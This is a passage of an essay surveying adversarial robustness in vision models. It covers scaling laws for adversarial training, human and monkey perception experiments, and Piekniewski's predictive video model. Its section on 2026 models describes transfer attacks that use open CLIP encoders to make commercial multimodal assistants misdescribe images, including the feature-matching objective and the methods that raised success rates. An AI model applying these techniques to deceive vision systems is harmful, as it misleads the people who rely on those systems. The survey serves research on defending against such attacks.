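Even the most robust networks confidently label many pictures in which people see only noise. These are not adversarial examples, because a person would not assign them to any class, and tests of robust accuracy do not include them. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier could avoid labeling such pictures if it were allowed to answer "don't know". An attacker could then push ordinary photographs into that category, making the system useless without making it name the wrong object.

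## Would more data and computing power close the gap?

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but that the network labels differently from how people intended. He did not think that, by the time people were trying to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought that more computing power "in bounded in-universe amounts" would not remove them.

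Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed picture correctly probably takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he wrote, "adversarial training would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations". He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. The essay leans towards Christiano's view but says it may be too early to tell.

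If robustness needs more data and computing power than anyone can afford, Christiano could be right in principle while Yudkowsky is right in practice. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly the required data and computing power grow as robust accuracy improves.

### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved the theorem that Mądry cites in his slides, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their artificial problem, each input has d values. One class follows a hidden pattern, the other class follows its negative, and every value also carries normally distributed noise. The noise may be much larger than the pattern, with a standard deviation that grows as the fourth root of d. A single training example is then enough for over 99% clean accuracy. But under an L-infinity budget of ε, every learning method does little better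 than guessing, on average over random patterns, unless the number of examples n is at least about

n ≥ c · ε² · √d / log d, for some constant c.

Extra data can make a classifier more robust by averaging out noise, as a worked example shows. Suppose each input has 3,072 values, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. The simplest classifier uses one training example as a template. It multiplies each value of a new input by the matching value of the template and adds up the products. This gives the right class about 99.5% of the time. But the template is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit the noise as well as the pattern. An attacker who changes every value of the input by 0.5 can cut accuracy to about 1%. If the template is instead the average of ten examples, much of its noise cancels out, and accuracy under the same attack is about 98%.

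From a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 photograph, d grows 49-fold and its square root sevenfold. At a fixed ε, the theory implies that training needs roughly five to seven times as many examples. But this result assumes that an image is a single pattern plus noise, which is not true of photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every value is either +1 or −1, much like the ink and blank paper of MNIST. In that problem, a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two needs no extra data, so a suitable design can sometimes replace examples.

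### Why it takes more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) concerns the size of the network. They consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples of d values each. Its Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output can change as the input changes. If the network fits the training labels so closely that it must have memorised some of the random errors in them, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

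Lipschitz constant ≥ c · √(n · d / p).

The formula assumes inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. A network with as many parameters as examples can memorise the labels, but its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10 if c is 1. Lowering the Lipschitz constant to about 1 takes n · d parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, none of which may be astronomically large. It also assumes that the inputs have the geometric property behind the theorems on spheres, that any sizeable region lies close to nearly all the other points. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the true requirement may be much lower. Salvatore and colleagues estimated 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs, which would reduce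 the requirement to only a million parameters.

The law also applies only to networks that memorise their training data. It would require some 900 billion parameters for a network to memorise 300 million CIFAR-sized images smoothly. The record network of 2024 trained on that many images with 366 million parameters, but it saw each generated image only once or twice and so had little chance to memorise them. Even where the law applies, a large enough network can be smooth, but training may still not make it so.

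### A formula for robust accuracy

The theorems don't establish how much robustness a given amount of data and computing power produces on real images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by adversarially training convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images each. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data.

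What is new in theirs is a term for the quality of the images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, F, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, and with their fitted constants filled in, the law is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

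The loss here is the TRADES loss. A second fit converts it into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss.

The first term of the law shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Halving the first takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Neither change affects the third term. For the record-holding network, which trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum corresponds to 73.6% robust accuracy, almost exactly what the network achieved. The third term, which scale cannot reduce, makes up four-fifths of that sum.

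The table gives the law's predictions for larger networks and datasets, both with images from the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had and with perfect images.

| Parameters and images | Training operations | Robust accuracy, best generator | Robust accuracy, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| Ten times as many of each | 1.4 × 10²³ | 77.8% | 82.9% |
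| A hundred times as many of each | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | no limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

A hundredfold increase in computing power thus adds four or five points, and the next hundredfold increase adds less. By this estimate, a perfect generator would improve the record network about as much as a hundred times the computing power would.

The law also showed that earlier researchers had used their computing power inefficiently by training networks that were too large on too few images. A network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same number of operations. When the images are good, it is best to increase parameters and images at about the same rate, as with language models.

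Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect training images. A cluster of 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. For that amount of computation, their equations give a network with around 3 trillion parameters, trained on around 45 trillion images. Human accuracy is itself only about 90%, because people also misread some of the attacked images.

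### How far can the formula be trusted?

The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extrapolates some 700 million times beyond the record training run, and near a plateau, small errors in the fit can change the estimate greatly. With the constants above, the law gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and cannot exceed 89.8%, slightly below the human estimate of 90.5%. If the floor of the loss were 0.44 instead of 0.48, about 10²⁷ operations would be enough to reach 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated equation to the same kind of data and found a floor of 0.52. That floor would limit accuracy to 86.8%, so no amount of computing power would be enough to reach the human estimate.

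The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. It relies on a straight line fitted to networks with much higher losses, and below a loss of 0.34 that line would give more than 100% accuracy. The true relationship must bend somewhere, and nobody knows whether it bends before the plateau.

The general trend is better supported than the exact figures. All three methods that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit the data showed steeply diminishing returns, and the law correctly predicted results for two generators that they had left out of the fit. But every network was a WideResNet trained by the same method on the same dataset. A scaling law describes how much one training setup improves with scale, and a better setup would have a different law. Bartoldson and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

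The result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over the paradigm. Piekniewski's view implies that robust accuracy should stall well short of human reliability, and the law predicts such a stall, at about 84%, with the generators of 2024. With perfect images, the predicted ceiling is close to human accuracy, so the feedforward design alone would not rule out a match, though reaching it would cost more than anyone could pay.

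### Larger adversarially trained models

No one appears to have tested the CIFAR-10 law with a much larger training run, and the record from 2024 still stands.

For ImageNet, Zeyu Wang, Xianhang Li and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the CIFAR-10 record holder (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). It is among the largest publicly described image models trained this way. Their training data came from DataComp-1B, which contains over a billion captioned web images. To save computing power, they did most of the training on reduced images with weak attacks, then finished with a shorter stage on full images with stronger ones. They report about 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, which was 11.4 points above the previous record and is well above the best ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*.

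Scale brought a gain of 11 points, which is the kind of progress Christiano expected and much larger than the three points by which Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous CIFAR-10 record. ImageNet had more room for improvement, since few researchers could afford adversarial training on datasets larger than ImageNet itself. But a change of four brightness steps still fools the network on many photographs it otherwise classifies correctly. Yudkowsky's test is also harder than any leaderboard, because he wrote of flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, whereas AutoAttack is a fixed test.

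Recent work on text suggests that defending a model could take less computing power, relative to its original training, as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of text classifiers, including spam filters, built from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The computing power needed to bring the success rate of a strong gradient-based attack below 10% grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size, while that used for the original training grew in direct proportion to size. A model ten times larger therefore needed only about four times as much computing power for its defence. The exponent may not carry over to images, because classifying spam is very different from vision and the target was resistance to one attack of fixed strength. If a similar exponent did hold for images, a developer with enough computing power to train a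 very large vision model could also defend it.

### Does ordinary training become robust with scale?

Most large vision models are trained on vast image collections to be accurate on ordinary inputs, without adversarial training, so any robustness would be a by-product. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 such models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included several versions of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

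The researchers altered ImageNet photographs while keeping the object recognisable, for example by shifting the colours, overlaying translucent geometric patterns or adding blur and bad weather. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after such a change. Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.16 percentage points in this rate. At that pace, halving a 30% rate would take more than 50,000 times as much data.

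Even this may overstate the value of data, because the models with more data were usually also larger. With both factors in one equation, the fit was

success rate in % = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

A tenfold increase in data then lowers the attack success rate by less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. Attacks on the best model, the largest DINOv2, succeeded 10.3% of the time, about half the rate the equation predicts. That model has 1.1 billion parameters but learned from only 142 million carefully selected pictures. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, though in their equation the number of parameters has the strongest influence.

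They also fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures covered with geometric patterns. Even faint patterns had fooled it before, but afterwards it came close to human accuracy on similar patterns. The improvement did not carry over to new colour schemes. For a known type of change, brief targeted training therefore helped more than a great deal of extra data.

Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that none of these attacks used gradients. They tested visible changes chosen without looking inside the model, so their result provides little evidence about the worst change within a small budget. The experiments with CLIP showed that a model can become much better at handling the first kind of change and still fail against the second. CLIP also accepts at least as wide a range of strange pictures as an ordinary classifier does, judging by the size of its perceptual manifolds.

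### Open vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP-style encoder to turn the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question. If an attack changes those numbers, the language model bases its answer on a false description of the picture.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that such models scored close to zero under attack when they had no special protection. Adversarially trained versions did substantially better. Randomly altering the image before it reached the encoder also raised unprotected models to about the level of the robust ones. Malik and colleagues recommend this as a defence against black-box attackers, but a white-box attacker could average over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did to break earlier randomised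 defences.

A test of two open models seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports PGD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

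The losses of less than ten points at 8/255 are poor evidence of robustness. They would be remarkably small for models with no adversarial training, and the right-hand columns suggest that the attack was weak. LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the picture entirely, and Llama's accuracy rose when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as warning signs of a failed attack. Some questions are also easy to guess without the picture, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one or formed part of it. Llama's clean accuracy was far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports, probably because of how the researchers had set it up.

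The same paper cites an earlier study in which neither a larger language model nor a higher-resolution encoder improved robustness. But robustness can differ greatly between designs. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes targeted attacks on small open models, one of which made a model describe a picture of a military tank as "an ambulance". The success rate passed 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The two models are roughly the same size, so scale cannot explain the difference. Phi may be more robust, or it may need an attack designed for it.

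### The strongest models of 2026

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for the leading commercial models, so they attack open encoders and rely on transfer. The attacker takes a source picture x, picks a target picture showing something else, and looks for a small change that makes the first resemble the second inside several encoders at once:

minimise over δ: the sum, over the open encoders, of the distance between the features of x + δ and the features of the target picture.

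The resulting image still looks like the source to a person, but if the attack works, a commercial model asked to describe it will describe the target.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presented a stronger version of this attack. Earlier versions compared only the encoders' final outputs. Nie and colleagues found that open models resemble one another at least as closely in the layers just before the output as in the output itself, so they matched the target across several late layers. They also switched off random parts of the encoders during the search, and penalised changes that worked on one encoder but not on another. The attack used three public CLIP models, without querying the models it was meant to fool. The table compares it with an earlier attack that used the same three CLIP models.

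| Model | Success of earlier attack | Success of new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 would have appeared to resist about 70% of the time if tested only with the earlier attack. Having the models reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the attack more effective.

Attackers are still refining the approach. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported that its attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and commercial models. The method matches small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varies brightness and colour balance during the search so that the change does not depend on the quirks of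 one encoder.

Models can misread an altered image completely. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered photograph of a panda that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model described as a dog when used through their normal browser interfaces. For *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered a generated picture of a woman so that its features matched those of a man. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 the original and the altered copy side by side, it answered that they were two different people and gave their apparent genders as the reason.

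These success rates are not directly comparable with robust accuracy on RobustBench. Attacks of this type commonly allow changes of up to 16/255, four times the standard ImageNet budget, and their success is judged on free-text descriptions instead of fixed labels. Outsiders also can't tell whether the developers used any adversarial training. But the attackers had no access to the models they were fooling and relied on far smaller surrogates. An attacker with the models' own gradients would very probably succeed more often, or with smaller changes.

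## Can people be fooled by the same images?

In comparing networks with human vision, Piekniewski assumes that people resist the attacks that fool networks. Pal and colleagues assume the same when they infer from people's ability to classify photographs that a robust classifier exists. Nobody has properly tested this assumption, because the standard attacks need gradients, which can't be computed for a human brain.

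Estimating gradients from a person's answers isn't practical either. Each of a photograph's 150,528 values would take two queries, so a volunteer viewing one picture per second would need three and a half days without a break to supply a single gradient, and an attack takes many steps. A person also reports a label instead of a probability, and a slight change to one value would almost never change the label.

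Testing people on pictures with random noise is easy but reveals little about the worst case. Someone could ignore thousands of random changes and still be sensitive to a much smaller change in the right direction, as ordinary networks are.

Researchers instead attack a network and show the altered pictures to people. This is a transfer attack with a person as the target. As with other transfer attacks, a failure could mean either that the target, here human vision, is robust or that the network was a poor surrogate for it.

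Adversarial examples are normally defined as pictures that people still label correctly, so by that definition none could fool a person. Experiments on people therefore need a different definition of a mistake. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people gave the original picture. They chose changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally keep that label.

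### A glimpse of a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They first added a layer to each network that blurs the edges of the picture more than its centre, as the eye does. The pictures belonged to three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack altered each picture so that the networks would classify it as the other member of its pair, changing each pixel value by at most 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

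The researchers showed each picture to volunteers for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then covered it with flickering patterns and asked which of the two classes it belonged to. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that the researchers had not used to make them, while the upside-down versions succeeded less than 1.5% of the time.

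The 38 volunteers also made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which has several of the same authors, reports an increase of four to nine percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment.

A perturbation might cause errors just by making a picture harder to read. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes on offer, such as an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. Volunteers who had to choose between cat and dog picked the targeted class more often than chance. This held for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations carried some information about the targeted class that people could pick up.

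With no time limit, people were generally not fooled. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and a very short glimpse leaves little time to use the feedback. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback may make people robust, which would support Piekniewski's case for recurrent systems, or people may still be vulnerable, but to different images from those that fool feedforward networks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used no attack designed for a visual system with feedback.

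The allowed changes to the pictures were also large. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and unlimited time, the error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls. They acknowledge that changes of this size may work partly by hiding features that people need to recognize the image.

### A weak bias with unlimited time

To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class instead of asking what was in the picture. For example, both pictures might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The omelette gives no reason to prefer either, so any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

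In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants tended to choose the picture that the networks rated closer to the class. The average preference was only a few percentage points above chance, but it was reliable and grew with the perturbation budget. It appeared even at 2/255, half the standard ImageNet budget. In one experiment, the researchers showed the same pair and changed only the question, from "more like a cat" to "more like a truck", and people's choices changed accordingly. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain this change.

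The bias was far weaker in people than in a network. At 2/255, people chose the picture that the attack favoured 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the attack did so 85.3% of the time. If each choice is a comparison with normally distributed noise, the perturbation's effect relative to that noise was about 20 times weaker in people. Inattentive participants account for some of the difference, since random clicks pull the average towards 50%. Even at 16/255, people made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed.

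Veerabadran and colleagues also asked 396 people to choose between pictures perturbed using a convolutional network and pictures perturbed using an attention-based one. People more often chose those made with the attention-based network. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the network also relied somewhat more on shape. The visual cortex inspired convolution but not attention, so resemblance to the brain's layout is probably not the main reason the attacks transfer to people. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

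This result complicates Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks use faint patterns that people ignore. People seem to respond to some of these patterns, but normally give them so little weight that the visible object determines their answer.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, 2022). They recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system whose neurons respond to complex features such as faces and objects. This area corresponds roughly to the last layer of a classifier before the output.

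They could not compute gradients through the monkey's visual system, so they trained a network to imitate it:

1. Start with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and add an output for each of 21 recording sites.
2. Use PGD on this model to find changes that should raise or lower the response at each site as far as possible.
3. Show the original and altered pictures to the monkey, for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
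4. Retrain the model on the recordings and repeat with new pictures the next day.

For a site with response r(x) to picture x, they measured

sensitivity = the average over pictures of the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| found within the budget, divided by σ,

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies from one picture to another. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between neurons, measured in spikes per second, and the units of an artificial network.

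The units of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while those of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better model would produce stronger attacks. Retraining the model between the second and sixth days of the experiment increased the effect of the smallest image changes by a factor of 2.7.

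Some of the neurons' responses changed greatly. An L2 change of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred class. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, that is less than three brightness steps per value. With a change of 10, the average response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred class, although the altered pictures usually didn't look like that class. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two pictures were identical, and they detected an L2 change of 1 only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

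Guo and colleagues point out a paradox: primates appear to see robustly, yet their neurons are easy to disturb. Later stages of the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons, or primate vision may be less robust than it seems. The experiment measured single sites, each under an attack designed for that site alone, and did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything. It does not support the idea that a robust system needs neurons far more stable than the units of today's robust networks.

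### Redirecting what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people's judgements of adversarial images. They used PGD to attack four versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed 119 people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each. The participants then chose among nine kinds of animal, with no time limit.

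Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on changes up to an L2 length of 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and the researchers estimated that people's judgements withstand random changes of up to 30. Changes computed on the ordinary network also had little effect. But when the changes were computed on the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a length of 30 no longer matched the original picture.

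The researchers could also choose what people would report instead. People named the target animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on how much the image could change, did not have this effect. The targeted attack also succeeded 55% of the time on everyday pictures from the internet and 70% of the time on random noise. The attack disrupted people's answers about as often at all viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on the very short viewing times that Elsayed and colleagues used.

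Disrupting people's judgments took about twice as large a change as disrupting those of a robust, adversarially trained network at the same rate. The comparison is reasonably fair because the network tested was a separately trained copy, so the attack had to transfer to it too. By this measure, the adversarially trained network is much closer to people than to an ordinary network.

A length of 30 is small compared with 130, but not by the standards of other tests. Spread evenly, it moves every value by about 20 brightness steps, five times the standard ImageNet budget. Guo and colleagues describe changes of 21 to 43, used in an earlier monkey experiment, as clearly visible. They also cite a 2020 demonstration by Tramèr and others that, with a budget above 20, anyone can change what people see by pasting in another object, without using a network.

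The arithmetic shows why. Squared differences add up over the pixels, so replacing a fraction s of one photograph with part of another typically produces a change of

130 × √s.

Setting this equal to 30 gives s of about 5%, or a square 52 pixels wide. That is large enough to hold a recognisable bird or frog, so a person who reports a bird has not made a mistake if the square shows one.

The attacks by Gaziv and colleagues stopped most people from reporting the animal originally in the picture, so they did more than paste in a small object. The result shows that changes that alter a robust network's answer often also alter what the picture appears to show. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed this by eye in 2018, and Gaziv and colleagues confirmed it with measurements. The result does not show that people have the same weakness as ordinary networks, whose labels change when nothing visible has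 changed.

### When the original label no longer fits

If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, some of the altered images in the standard tests may no longer match their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with their record-holding network, which AutoAttack fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered versions, and the three people also classified the originals.

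On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the altered images, and each did much worse than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid adversarial data, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to show a clear object.

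If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%. This figure is the basis for the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, and it is close to the scaling-law plateau for perfect training images. The stricter count of 727 is 7.3% of the test images. Both estimates are rough because only three people took part, all three knew the purpose of the research, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of the originals too.

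| Images counted | Record network | People (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 attacked images | 73.7% | 90.5% | 16.8 points |
| The 9,273 valid images | 79.5% | 96.5% | 17.0 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the gap unchanged. Invalid images therefore don't explain why the best network does worse than people, though they help explain why no classifier could reach 100% on this test. The comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack searched for the network's weak points, not theirs.

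### Do people and networks agree on strange images?

If an attack transfers between two systems, they share some sensitivities, but they may still classify images very differently. Earlier experiments reached conflicting conclusions. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines give to fooling images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and images. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped almost to chance. They suggest that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

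A powerful attack does not necessarily affect features that matter to people. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) describes a trade-off between an attack's strength and its relevance to human perception, and aims to overcome that trade-off.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested robust networks with controversial stimuli, images made to provoke disagreement between two models. In earlier work it cites on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. But when the images were made to provoke disagreement between two robust networks, people often couldn't recognise anything in them.

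Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching among the pictures that an image generator can produce. For two classifiers with output probabilities p₁ and p₂ and two different classes A and B, they looked for a generator input u that would

maximise over u: log p₁(A | image(u)) + log p₂(B | image(u)).

The sum is high only if the first classifier confidently chooses A and the second confidently chooses B. The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it.

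The study used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. The six possible pairs of classifiers yielded 1,008 images in eight classes, such as lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. They had unlimited time, chose between the two disputed classes and said how confident they were.

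Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of judgements on the images made with it. The average across all four had to be 50% however people answered, so it isn't evidence against the classifiers. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and their scores on those images must add up to 100%.

The design allows the four classifiers to score very differently. If one had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged 38%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers based on each classifier's own preferences, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how far all four were from human judgement. Better evidence comes from comparing people with one another and from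 testing classifiers that weren't used to make the images.

| Used to predict a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made with them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

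The last row gives the range for the four sets of images, one for each classifier. People agreed with one another often enough to show that the images were not meaningless. The 17 further classifiers, taken from the RobustBench leaderboard, agreed with people more often than chance, but their agreement above chance was only a little over half of that between two people. They agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy were not detectably closer to human judgement.

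This is good evidence of a real difference, but the difference would be smaller on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues kept only images on which two robust classifiers disagreed strongly, and other robust classifiers probably share some of the same weak points. They didn't select images on which people disagree. They acknowledge that individual people may also have weak points, which remain hidden because it is so difficult to target one person. They also tested no ordinary networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether, or how much, adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people.

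The result is consistent with the transfer that Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable only for images close to natural photographs. It does not directly constrain the answers for images far from any photograph, such as a generated shape halfway between a lion and a race car. Two robust networks can therefore both rely on visible features and still place the boundary between classes differently.

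### Do machines and people fail in different ways?

As Piekniewski observed, an imperceptible change that reverses an ordinary network's answer has almost no effect on a person's. The preferences that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in people are far too small to remove this difference. But the two kinds of failure are related, since the same perturbations push people slightly in the same direction as the network.

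His inference that machine vision may be "on a wrong path" is weaker. Gaziv and colleagues attacked ordinary and robust networks that had the same feedforward design and learned by gradient descent. Adversarial training alone raised the attacks' disruption rate in people from almost nothing to 90%. Much of the difference between human and machine failures therefore comes from what networks learn to rely on. But robust classifiers still disagree with one another, and higher robust accuracy did not reduce that disagreement, which is a problem for the repair camp.

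The evidence can't establish how robust people are because, as with a network, resistance to any one attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. People appeared almost unaffected by perturbations with an L2 norm of 30 when these were generated from an ordinary ResNet-50, but not when they were generated from a robust one. Human vision is still the standard for pictures that keep their original content, but it does not prove that any visual system could withstand an attacker with access to its gradients.

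## Do other kinds of vision system hold up better?

If feedforward networks trained by gradient descent are the wrong way to build machine vision, a rival system should keep more of its accuracy on the same pictures, under an attack designed for it that may change each picture by no more than the same amount. Studies of many rivals report gains, but in several cases the gain came from allowing much smaller changes, from using random noise instead of an attack, or from an attack that failed for technical reasons.

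### Piekniewski's predictive vision model

Piekniewski's blog post offered the predictive vision model as a remedy. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) describes the model, which learns without labels by predicting video. It cuts each frame of 96 by 96 pixels into 256 tiles and gives each tile to a small network called a unit. Five smaller layers sit above these units, the last with a single unit, for a total of 350 units.

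At time t, a unit receives a signal Pₜ, which is either the 108 colour values of its tile or the outputs of the units below it. It also receives context from its neighbours and from higher layers, along with a running average of its signal, the latest change and its last prediction error. It compresses all this into 49 numbers, Hₜ, and uses them to predict its next signal:

Hₜ = σ( W_h · [Pₜ, recent history, context] )

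predicted Pₜ₊₁ = σ( W_p · Hₜ ).

W_h and W_p are the unit's weights, and σ is a smooth function that maps each number to between 0 and 1. The unit sends Hₜ up as a signal, and sideways and down as context. When the next frame arrives, the unit compares it with the prediction and adjusts its own weights. Unlike in backpropagation, no error signal has to travel through the whole hierarchy.

It is reasonable to expect such a system to see more reliably. Predicting video rewards a network for learning how shadows, motion and lighting change an object's appearance, while a label such as "airplane" carries little of this information. Context from higher layers might also correct an implausible detail in one tile.

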